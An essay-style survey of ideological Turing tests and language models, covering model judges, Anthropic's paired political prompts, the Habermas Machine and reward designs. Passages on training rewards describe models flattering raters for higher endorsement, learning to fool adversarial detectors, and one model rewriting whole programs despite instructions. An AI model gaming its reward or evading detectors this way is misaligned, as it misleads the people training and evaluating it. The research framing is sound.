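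These tests also depend on things that have nothing to do with the view. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Caplan listed the questions he most feared. He doesn't follow the news, so a question about a minor political scandal would expose him, and one about sports would expose him even more easily. He doubted that he could imitate moods such as ambivalence and angst, or the vocabulary of contemporary liberals. He thought it might be easier to imitate a liberal from the 1930s.

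He also worried that, when asked for arguments, he might get carried away and defend things that real liberals take for granted. This would be a fair way to catch him, because knowing what people don't feel they need to defend is part of knowing their view. Catching him because he can't name a quarterback would be unfair, since it would only show that he doesn't watch football.

Longer conversations don't necessarily make detection easier. When Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15 minutes instead of five, judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages but took a prompted GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, though they still recognised ELIZA as a machine. Mastroianni similarly argues that an outsider might become unconvincing over 1,000 words, but so might a real Democrat who has never had to write that much about being one, and that everybody may start to look suspicious under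 questioning.

If the results from Granada are a guide, what judges ask matters more than how long they have. But when judges make up their own questions, some outsiders get harder ones than others. Arsal and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same road to cross, but their judges couldn't ask any questions.

Collins and his colleagues found a compromise for large studies. They first run live games and keep the judges' questions and the genuine answers. About 200 outsiders then answer these questions online, which gives around ten imitations for each set of questions. Software pairs each imitation with the genuine answers to the same questions, and about 50 new judges from the group read the pairs and say who is pretending, with two judges for each pair.

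This also works well for ideological Turing tests. Proponents can write questions in small groups, and the researcher can discard any about football. Because judges see a genuine answer beside every imitation, they can't call everything real, as Mastroianni's readers tended to. But judges can't ask follow-up questions. An outsider who answers the question about the wood with "it depends" won't have to say what it depends on unless the proponents thought to ask that beforehand.

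## Testing language models, and using them as judges

A language model can play either part in an ideological Turing test. It can act as the outsider and state a view for proponents to judge, or it can replace the proponents and judge what others write. A *model judge* is faster and cheaper than human raters. Brand and colleagues needed 1,200 raters for three topics, and a developer who wants to test a new model every week can't recruit 200 vegans each time. But a model judge only predicts what vegans would accept, so somebody has to check its predictions against the judgments of real vegans.

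### A model of Daniel Dennett

In an early test, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues took GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and trained it further on Daniel Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and kept four of the model's answers to each, without choosing the best ones. For each question, readers saw Dennett's answer alongside the model's four and tried to pick out his.

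A reader guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected at least 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, and ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

The model failed this detection test, since experts picked Dennett's answer far more often than they would have by guessing. They picked one of the model's answers the other 49% of the time, but that figure can overstate how many of its answers could pass for Dennett's. For example, an expert who can always rule out three of the model's answers but can't choose between the fourth and Dennett's will be wrong half the time, although only a quarter of the model's answers were good enough to confuse her.

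GPT-3 is several generations old, and *Who are you?* (2026) cites newer systems built to imitate particular people, so experts would probably find the test harder if it were repeated. A repeat would need another philosopher, because Dennett died in 2024.

### Few researchers have asked the proponents

Researchers have seldom asked proponents of a view whether they accept a model's account of it. Most of the recent work that sounds similar measures something else.

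The closest case is in *Just the Facts* (2026), which studies whether conversations with an AI make people less confident in conspiracy theories. Participants first describe a theory in their own words. A model condenses the description into one sentence, with instructions to write something the participant "would concur with", and the participant then rates how far they believe that sentence. This resembles Rogers's check with a single judge, but the researchers wanted the rating to measure belief, and it can't also measure whether the summary is faithful. A low rating could mean that the participant doubts the theory or that the model misstated it. Asking separately whether the sentence says what the participant meant would distinguish the two. The standard prompt also told the model to leave out the evidence for the belief, so even a perfect summary would lack the reasons that a reconstruction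 needs.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said how much they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but right less than 75% of the time. Judges in an ideological Turing test have a different task, which is to identify writers who don't hold the view they present.

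That difference complicates any detection test that includes a model. If vegans spot the model's statement, they may have noticed that it misses something about veganism, or only that it reads like a chatbot. A researcher could have another model rephrase every statement in the same style, so that style no longer reveals who wrote it. Rephrasing might change the meaning of the vegans' statements, so the vegans who wrote them should check the new versions.

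Persuasion studies don't show whether a model can state a view faithfully either. Tappin, Tsakiris and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write persuasive messages in the language of the American parties and tested them on 4,955 people. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human experts, and having it play a partisan made no significant difference overall. But a message can persuade undecided voters without giving any reason that a Republican would recognize as his own.

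Religion would be a good subject for a direct test, because many religious groups have written creeds as well as living members. So far, researchers have instead asked believers whether they expect religion to come up in answers to ethical and personal questions. Four American universities collected 11,250 of these ratings from 1,125 adults for a benchmark called AllFaith, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). Developers can use the ratings to learn when people want a model to mention religion, but not whether Catholics would accept what the model says Catholics believe.

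A researcher could find that out with the procedure that Brand and colleagues used for vegans and Brexit voters, adding only a model as a third kind of writer alongside the proponents and the human outsiders. The comparison with human outsiders matters because a model that falls half a point short of the genuine baseline may still do better than most people.

### A world of sentient triangles

A model trained on hundreds of summaries of Nozick may be able to produce another one without being able to apply his theory. Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, set a task that recall alone can't solve. They described a world of sentient triangles, squares, pentagons and other flat shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape can influence how many angles it gets. They asked seven models what would make this world just according to John Rawls,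 and what would make it just according to Nozick. A Google search had found nothing connecting either philosopher with geometric shapes, so the models probably had no answer to copy.

Rawls thought that just principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their place in society. He argued that they would accept inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities did the most for the worst-off. So a follower of Rawls would ask whether a council full of triangles does anything for the hexagons. A follower of Nozick wouldn't treat the triangles' advantage alone as proof of injustice, and would ask whether anyone has violated a shape's rights.

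Asghari and Biały first checked whether the models had seen the philosophers' work. They used *perplexity*, which is close to 1 when a model predicts nearly every word of a passage with confidence and rises as its predictions get worse. They could measure it for four of the models. The opening of the Declaration of Independence scored 1.3 to 1.5, and a random quotation from a colleague scored 140 to 260. A famous passage from Rawls scored 2.3 to 4.0 and one from Nozick 3.2 to 13.9, so the models very probably knew both.

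They then marked the answers as they would mark students' essays:

| Philosopher | Models that recalled the theory | Models that applied it to the shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7, and 1 partly |
| Nozick | 4 of 7, and 1 partly | 4 of 7 |

Some of the mistakes were serious. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B described Nozick's theory as "justice as fairness", which is Rawls's name for his own theory. Meta's larger Llama model recalled several of Nozick's ideas but then applied a principle of non-discrimination that isn't his. Google's Gemma-2-27B summarized Nozick poorly but then applied his theory correctly.

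QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba trained to reason at length, did best. On Rawls, it first proposed compensating the shapes with many angles. It then reconsidered because Rawls allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. It suggested that triangles might keep their advantage if the council's policies helped the pentagons and hexagons.

The marking seems generous in places. Llama-3.1-8B got credit for applying Rawls, even though it misread the scenario and treated the shapes with few angles as the disadvantaged ones. QwQ lost no mark for concluding that, for Nozick, the system is just if the shapes acquired their angles justly. But Nozick's principle of acquisition is about how people come to own things, and he thought we are entitled to our natural assets in any case.

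Asghari and Biały judged the answers against their own understanding of the texts. That is reasonable when the two philosophers are dead and can't judge the answers themselves, but the study had no human answers for comparison. They could have mixed in answers by students or Nozick scholars and marked them all without knowing who wrote which. They also acknowledge that an answer in which the writer stops and reconsiders may seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores. The design resembles the rail supporter's question about the wood behind the house, because the outsider has to work out what the view implies in a case that nobody has written up.

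### When a model speaks for a group

A model's account of Rawls's or Nozick's views can be checked against their books, but an account of a group's views can only be checked against its members, who disagree with each other. Models tend to leave out that disagreement when they describe what a group believes.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested four models on 16 demographic identities, with 3,200 human participants. They compared what a model wrote when told to answer as a member of a group with what real members wrote, and with what outsiders wrote when they imagined being members. For some groups, the model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations. The researchers argue that this is to be expected, because much of what is written about a group comes from outsiders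 and the training text rarely identifies the writer. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did, since training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words.

Bisbee and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real people from a large American election survey and had it rate how warmly each person felt towards various political and social groups. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than real people's. They then estimated how characteristics such as age and party were related to the ratings. In 48% of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the one based on real people, and in about a third of those cases it had the opposite sign.

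An ideological Turing test can easily miss this kind of error. Suppose 60% of vegans would give animal suffering as their main reason, 25% the climate and 15% their health. A researcher asks a model for a vegan's main reason 100 times, and it writes about animal suffering 98 times. Vegans would probably accept nearly all of these statements, and nobody could pick one out as fake, but together they greatly underrepresent vegans whose main reason is the climate or their health. To find the error, the researcher has to compare the whole set of statements with a set from real vegans. Yeomans's question about the most common arguments comes closer to doing this.

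Caricature is slightly different from flattening. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang count a simulation as a caricature if the persona recognisably changes the text and the text exaggerates features associated with that persona at the expense of the topic. For example, a simulated vegan might bring up slaughterhouses when asked about parking. They found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

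Researchers can also caricature a view when they define what a model should imitate. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos trained three small models to take five positions in American politics. They define the most conservative position as holding rigid stances, "prioritizing ideological purity over compromise". Few conservatives would describe themselves like that. The training material was better than the definition, since it included statements by real politicians, drawn from a collection of 250,760. They found that the training changed the models' positions substantially, while telling a model which ideology to adopt added little. They compared the results with politicians' votes and with political tests, but they could also have asked a sample of conservatives whether the conservative model sounded right.

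### Anthropic's paired prompts

Developers have mostly measured whether a model treats two sides alike, which is easier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the best-documented example in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. For example, one might be a request to argue for the Democrats' health care policy and the other a request to argue for the Republicans'. The prompts cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, analysis and jokes.

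A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read both replies and scored them in three ways:

- *Even-handedness* is whether the model helped equally with both requests, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- *Opposing perspectives* is whether a reply acknowledged the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals* are replies in which the model declined to help.

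The judge gave a probability for each, which Anthropic converted to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of yes verdicts. A dash means Anthropic's post gives the figure only in a chart.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
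| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 28% on opposing perspectives and corrected this to 35% eleven days later, so early press reports may have the lower number. The comparison between companies is also rough, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that these prompts can change the results noticeably. According to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, Anthropic reported neutrality scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which are so high that the measure can hardly distinguish the leading models.

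None of these scores measures whether either reply is faithful. Suppose a model gets a pair of requests about ObamaCare and writes:

> Everyone deserves health care. The law helped people to get insurance, and it was a step forward for the country.

> Everyone deserves freedom. The law made insurance cost more, and it was a step back for the country.

The replies match in length, tone and depth, so a judge who only compares them has no reason to lower the pair's score. But supporters would notice that the replies leave out people with existing illnesses, whom insurers could no longer turn away, and opponents would notice that they leave out the penalty for not buying insurance, so neither side would say that the model had stated its case. The judge is also supposed to look for helpful replies, so a strict judge might fail this pair for saying too little. A judge would find it harder to catch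 two fluent, detailed replies that each gave the wrong reasons.

Some models judge more strictly than others. Anthropic repeated the test on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the judge, and describes the results in an appendix to the post. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them said little more than that the issue is complex and people disagree about it, while Claude judged that those pairs were not even-handed.

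Two faithful replies can also fail, because if a user asks what research supports each of two policies and economists have studied only one, an accurate model will write much more about that one. The opposing perspectives score is even further from an ideological Turing test, because a supporter of ObamaCare explaining her reasons doesn't usually finish with the case for repeal. Anthropic says other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

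### "The best case its defenders would make"

In its post on political bias, Anthropic also lists the ability to pass an ideological Turing test among the behaviours it wants from Claude, and explains this as "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". The company tries to produce these behaviours partly through training that rewards certain character traits and partly through Claude's system prompt.

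In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to treat a request to argue for a position as a request for "the best case its defenders would make", even if Claude strongly disagrees. This phrase can mean a steelman, if the reader stresses "best case", or a faithful reconstruction, if the reader stresses "its defenders would make". The iron man version of Nozick, with its guaranteed minimum, fits only the first reading. Claude can satisfy both by choosing the strongest of the arguments that defenders actually use. The November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps the phrase and is more specific about politicians. If a user asks for a critique or defence of a politician, Claude should use the arguments that "real critics or supporters make".

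Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, explains why Claude can argue for a view it doesn't hold without being dishonest. It distinguishes sincere assertions, which express the speaker's own view, from performative ones, which both sides know do not express it. For example, Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay against vaccines at a user's request.

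But the system prompt also tells Claude to present the essay as the case that others would make. Presenting it that way makes a sincere claim about vaccine opponents, which is false if they would make a different case. The essay can therefore misinform readers about people who refuse vaccines even if it contains no lies about vaccines. An endorsement test could check for this by asking vaccine opponents whether the essay states their case.

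Claude is also instructed to end an argument for a position with opposing perspectives or disputes about the facts. This ending may be good for users, but it would interfere with such a test. Proponents who rated the whole reply would also be rating their critics' arguments, and in a detection test the ending would immediately identify Claude as the author. A tester can avoid this by asking for the statement alone, or by using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, where the tester can write a different system prompt.

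### Checking a model judge against people

Anthropic supports its choice of judge mainly by comparing it with other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. Higher agreement doesn't show that the models are more accurate than people, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. If they all associate libertarianism mainly with rewarding hard work, they will all wrongly accept the desert version of the Chamberlain argument as Nozick's.

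A model judge's assessment can also depend on things other than the text, such as who supposedly wrote it. Spitale (2025) and a co-author had four models assess 4,800 statements, for a total of 192,000 assessments, and varied what they told the models about each statement's author. The models agreed with a statement much less when they were told, falsely, that its author came from China. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, agreement by the Chinese company DeepSeek's model fell by up to 75%, according to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*.

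Some precautions are easy. For *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used three judges from companies whose models weren't among the new ones under comparison, removed the models' names from the answers and shuffled the order for each judge. For *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), researchers repeated their scoring with four other models that are supposed to have different political leanings. If a Grok model and a Gemini model give similar scores, one company's slant probably isn't responsible. But such comparisons can't expose a misunderstanding that all the models share. For that, the researcher needs proponents:

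1. Collect the kinds of reconstruction the judge will have to deal with, by models and by human outsiders. Add genuine statements and some deliberate distortions, including straw men and iron men.
2. Have an odd number of proponents, perhaps nine, read each text and say whether they accept it as a statement of their view. The majority decides.
3. Use half of the texts to improve the judge's instructions, and keep the other half for the final check.
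4. Give the judge the same question that the proponents answered, without telling it who wrote the texts.
5. Compare its verdicts with the majority's, separately for each view and each kind of text.
6. Compare each proponent with the majority of the others, to see how well one person does at the same job.

Suppose the final check uses 200 reconstructions of the case for veganism, with these results:

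| | Vegans accept | Vegans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| Judge rejects | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge and the vegans agree on 126 + 36 = 162 texts, or 81%. That sounds good, but a judge that accepted everything would agree with the vegans 70% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. The judge accepts 75% of the texts and the vegans accept 70%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept a text 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time and both reject it 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time. They would agree on 60% by chance. Then

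kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.81 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.525

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge that accepted everything would score 0.

The same correction makes Anthropic's 92% agreement less impressive. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90%. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, so 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56. This figure is only illustrative, since the pass rates may have been different in the sample Anthropic used to compare judges.

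Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, but a researcher who wants to catch unfaithful accounts should look mainly at the texts the vegans rejected. The judge accepted 24 of those 60, or 40%. If individual vegans accept only 20% of the texts that most of the others reject, the judge makes this error twice as often as the people it replaces. With only 60 rejected texts, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from about 28% to 52%. Estimating it to within five points would take about 370 rejected texts, or more than 1,200 reconstructions at this rejection rate.

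Once she knows the judge's error rates, she can correct for them. Let *h* be the share of acceptable texts that the judge accepts (126 of 140, or 90%) and *f* the share of unacceptable texts that it accepts (40%). If it accepts a share *j* of a new model's reconstructions, the share that vegans would accept is roughly

(j − f) ÷ (h − f)

If the judge accepts 70%, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40), or 60%. The uncertainty about *f* alone gives a range of 47% to 68%, so a difference of a few points between two models would mean very little.

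The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often with the new model as it did with the old texts. The judge might accept more unfaithful accounts from a model that writes more fluently, which would make the corrected figure too high. The researcher should therefore have vegans rate a fresh sample whenever she tests a new model, though she will need far fewer vegans than if they had to rate everything.

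## Turning a pass into a training reward

A developer who can score reconstructions can also train a model on the scores. The procedure is much like training with a mathematics answer key:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as "State the case for veganism as a vegan would."
2. The model writes several reconstructions, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. Vegans, or a program that predicts their verdicts, score each reconstruction. This score is the reward.
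4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The difference is the reconstruction's *advantage*.
5. The program makes reconstructions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the cycle repeats.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for training with verifiable rewards. GRPO's central idea is to compare each text with the others in its group, so training can reinforce a poor reconstruction if the others are worse.

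### Three possible rewards

The first reward comes from an endorsement test:

R_endorse(y) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n − b

Here y is the reconstruction, n is the number of proponents who rate it, s₁ to sₙ are their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and b is the genuine baseline. A reward of zero means the reconstruction did as well as the average real statement.

The baseline doesn't affect which reconstructions training reinforces, because it is the same for every reconstruction of a view and cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average in step 4. The developer still needs it to interpret the results. If the average reward rises well above zero, the model is getting more approval than real vegans do, which may be a sign of flattery (the subject of the next section).

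The second reward comes from a detection test:

R_detect(y) = D(y)

D(y) is a detector's estimate of the probability that a real proponent wrote y. The detector is usually another language model, trained on examples to distinguish real proponents' texts from the model's. If it was trained on equal numbers of each, a D of 0.5 means that it rates both sources as equally likely.

The third reward uses a checklist of commitments:

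R_check(y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The list has k commitments. For each commitment j, cⱼ is 1 if the reconstruction states it and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wⱼ is larger for more important commitments. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this formula and point out that an answer key is the special case in which the list has one item.

### Four attempts at the case for veganism

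Suppose the model writes these four reconstructions:

| Name | Text |
|---|---|
| Kindness | "Animals can suffer, and most of us could be kinder to them." |
| Textbook | "Vegans maintain that it is wrong to harm animals for food that people do not need. They therefore avoid dairy and eggs as well as meat, refuse leather and wool, and hold that one can be healthy without animal products." |
| Omelette | "I gave up meat at fifteen and thought I was done. Then I found out what egg farms do with the male chicks, so no more omelettes. I still miss them." |
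| Prison | "Killing a pig for a sandwich is murder. Anyone who eats meat, eggs or cheese should be in prison." |

The developer's checklist has four commitments: harming animals for food we don't need is wrong (weight 3), giving up only meat isn't enough (2), the objection also covers leather and wool (1), and people can be healthy without animal products (1). The genuine baseline is 6.0, which is what the British vegans gave each other's arguments. I invented the ratings and the detector's probabilities.

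| Text | Average rating | R_endorse | R_detect | R_check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 6.6 | +0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Textbook | 6.1 | +0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Omelette | 5.4 | −0.6 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Prison | 3.1 | −2.9 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Group average | 5.3 | −0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Each reward has a different winner. Vegans agree most with Kindness, but many people who eat meat would agree with it too. The detector scores Omelette highest, which sounds like a person but never explains what is wrong with killing chicks. Textbook covers the whole checklist, but in words no vegan would use in casual conversation.

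The endorsement reward slightly reinforces Omelette, even though vegans rated it below the baseline, because its score of −0.6 is above the group's average of −0.7. The checklist reinforces Prison for covering the two most important commitments and doesn't penalise it for including a demand that few vegans would make. Gunjal and colleagues address this problem by adding checklist items for mistakes to avoid, which they call pitfalls. None of the four texts is above average on all three rewards.

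### What human ratings would cost

The endorsement reward is the most direct of the three, but paying people for it at every step would be expensive:

cost per step = prompts × reconstructions per prompt × raters per reconstruction × hours per rating × hourly pay

Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and used a batch size of 96. If the 96 counts prompts, each step produces 1,536 responses. If ten vegans rate each response, as in the British study, a step needs 15,360 ratings. The British raters took about ten seconds to rate a short reason. If a paragraph takes 30 seconds and raters earn $12 an hour, each rating costs ten cents, so a step takes 128 hours of work and costs $1,536. A thousand steps would cost about $1.5 million. If the 96 counts responses instead, a thousand steps would cost $96,000, which is still a lot for one view.

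Raters also cause delays, because the model can't write the next batch until it has learned from the ratings of the last one. If each batch took only 20 minutes to rate, a thousand steps would include two weeks of waiting. In the larger version, a rater could rate 40 texts in those 20 minutes, so each step would need 384 vegan raters.

So developers usually collect ratings once and train a second model to predict them. Ten vegans could rate each of 5,000 reconstructions for a total of $5,000, about the price of three steps in the larger version. The predicted average rating then replaces the real one in R_endorse, and the second model can score new texts in moments.

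A dedicated predictor may also do better than a general model judge. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model trained to predict people's ratings of feedback on stories. Its constructiveness scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.38 for a panel of model judges. Even 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings, though some of the rest must be disagreement among the raters.

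Sometimes a community has already left a record of what it approves of. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations to train a model to predict which of two papers scientists would receive better. Votes on a vegan forum might serve the same purpose, but people also vote for jokes and their friends' posts.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the nearest working system, which writes a statement that a small group, usually of five people, can endorse. Tessler and colleagues named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

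Each person first spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model proposes many possible group statements. A second model, the *personalised reward model*, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system counts the predicted rankings as equally weighted votes in a simulated election and shows the group the winners. People rank these themselves, then write criticisms of the favourite, and the system produces revised statements in the same way.

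To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They offered mediators a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

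A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions. The machine therefore won more endorsement without a detectable improvement in fairness, which matters if endorsement is used as a reward for faithfulness. The human mediators may already have been fair, or endorsement may depend on other things, such as good prose.

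The criticisms helped. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In another experiment, participants preferred revisions that took account of the criticisms to revisions by a version of the machine that wasn't given the criticisms. Rogers's neutral group similarly revises its summary until each side accepts it.

The Habermas Machine looks for common ground among people who disagree, whereas a reconstruction for an ideological Turing test should state one side's view even if the other side hates it. Tessler and colleagues trained the writing model on statements that people had rated highly, then used the predictor to choose among its outputs. They didn't use the predicted endorsements as rewards to update the writing model, though a developer could.

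The predictor seems to be the most valuable part. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed. The predictor was fairly small and dated, but it beat a much larger general-purpose model because it had learned from people's actual rankings. The system's training data came from 2,110 people in Britain, and over-65s were underrepresented.

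The same follow-up warns that the predictor may misread people who write in non-standard English or who struggle to express their views. It suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct them. Tessler and colleagues also worry that rewarding endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages that people can inspect.

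*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and come back for each round. A representative would have to state a person's view in their absence, so it would need to pass something like Rogers's test beforehand. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews criticisms of the Habermas Machine and finds a common complaint that endorsement isn't enough, and that people should also be able to trace how the system used their words and object to it.

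### Checklists as rewards

A checklist needs no raters during training, but someone has to write it. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine and science, guided by a reference answer, and had another model mark the responses. In one experiment on medical conversations, the model trained with checklists based on reference answers scored 35.9%, the one trained with checklists written by people scored 34.8%, and the one trained with checklists written without reference answers scored 32.0%.

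They got their best results by giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall score, instead of adding up the weights as in R_check. R_check is easier to inspect, but they found that fixed weights could be brittle. A fixed list of general virtues, such as being concise, did worse than lists written for each question.

This suggests that a checklist for veganism should come from what vegans have written rather than from a list of features of good arguments. Yeomans's question about a side's most common arguments would be one way to collect the items. Whoever chooses the items decides what the model will treat as the view. If the developer leaves out leather and wool, training won't reward the model for mentioning them.

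The 2025 paper *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* applies the method to ordinary instructions. A large model wrote yes-or-no checklists for 130,000 requests, then scored pairs of a smaller model's responses against them. It scored each item 25 times to reduce noise, and a short program helped check anything countable. Training then favoured the better response in each pair. Performance improved on all five of the researchers' tests, while the other automatic rewards they tried had mixed results.

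Checking every response against a long list of requirements takes a lot of computing. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method that needs less. A second model learns to pick the requirement that a response is most likely to fail, and a separate checker decides whether the response meets it. For the Omelette text, the second model might pick the missing claim that harming animals is wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports work in which combining answer keys for closed problems with checklists for open questions worked better than using either alone.

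### Detectors trained against the writer

A fixed detector soon becomes out of date, because the writing model learns to avoid the features that the detector uses to identify its text. Researchers therefore train the two together, rewarding the writing model when the detector misclassifies its text and the detector when it identifies that text correctly.

Cai and colleagues show their detector an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question. The detector reasons about both, then either tries to pick the expert's or declares a tie. The model gets a reward of 1 if the detector picks the model's answer, a smaller reward for a tie, and nothing otherwise. They tested this on arithmetic puzzles, harder mathematics and poetry. On the puzzles, training this way without an answer key worked almost as well as training with one.

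Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, keep the answer key and multiply the two rewards:

R(y) = C(y) × D(y)

C(y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. A model trained to fix faulty programs with the answer key alone learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. With the detector added, it made small repairs like those of human programmers.

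The table shows what these methods gained. All the trained models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Work | Task | Compared with | Score without the new reward | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Medical conversations | Training on a judge's single overall rating | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Following detailed instructions (InFoBench) | The model before training | 78.1% | 84.1% |
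| Cai and colleagues | Arithmetic puzzles | Best other method with no answer key | 40.7% | 54.4% (57.7% with an answer key) |
| Cai and colleagues | Harder mathematics | Best other method with no answer key | 49.3% | 57.5% (66.2% with an answer key) |
| Cai and colleagues | Poems preferred to an expert's | Best other method | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Damani and colleagues | Fixing faulty programs | Starting point | 50% | 65% |
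| Damani and colleagues | Stories preferred to a person's | Starting point | 2% | 22% |

Language models judged the medical answers, poems and stories, so those gains show that other models rated the results higher. None of the tasks required stating a view the writer doesn't hold.

The two detector studies got different results from training with a detector alone. Damani and colleagues also tried training without the answer key, and their model learned to make small repairs but not correct ones. They conclude that style is easier to imitate than correctness. Cai and colleagues' model did become more accurate, probably in part because their detector could reason and compare the model's answer with an expert's. For their smallest model, accuracy on the harder mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.9% without the reasoning and to 36.9% without the comparison. A detector for veganism should therefore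 probably compare the model's text with a real vegan's and work out what each implies, for example about wearing wool.

A detector that sees the full text may learn to rely on something trivial. When Damani and colleagues gave their detector whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the writing model's stories swung between long and short in response. Training was steadier when the detector saw only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. For an ideological Turing test, a developer could give the detector only a list of the claims and reasons in each text, so that spelling and length couldn't reveal the writer.

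Detectors can also correct the loss of variety that endorsement misses. In theory, the best possible detector gives

D = p ÷ (p + q)

where p is the share of real proponents' texts that are of a certain kind and q is the share of the model's texts that are. In the earlier example, 60% of vegans but 98% of the model's texts gave animal suffering as the main reason, so a text about suffering gets 0.60 ÷ 1.58, or 0.38. If 25% of vegans but only 1% of the model's texts give the climate, a text about the climate gets 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or 0.96. Training will push the model to mention the climate more often until the shares match and every kind of text gets 0.5. Something like this happened with the stories. More than half of those from the model trained without a detector had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of people's stories, and the detector brought the model closer to the human mixture.

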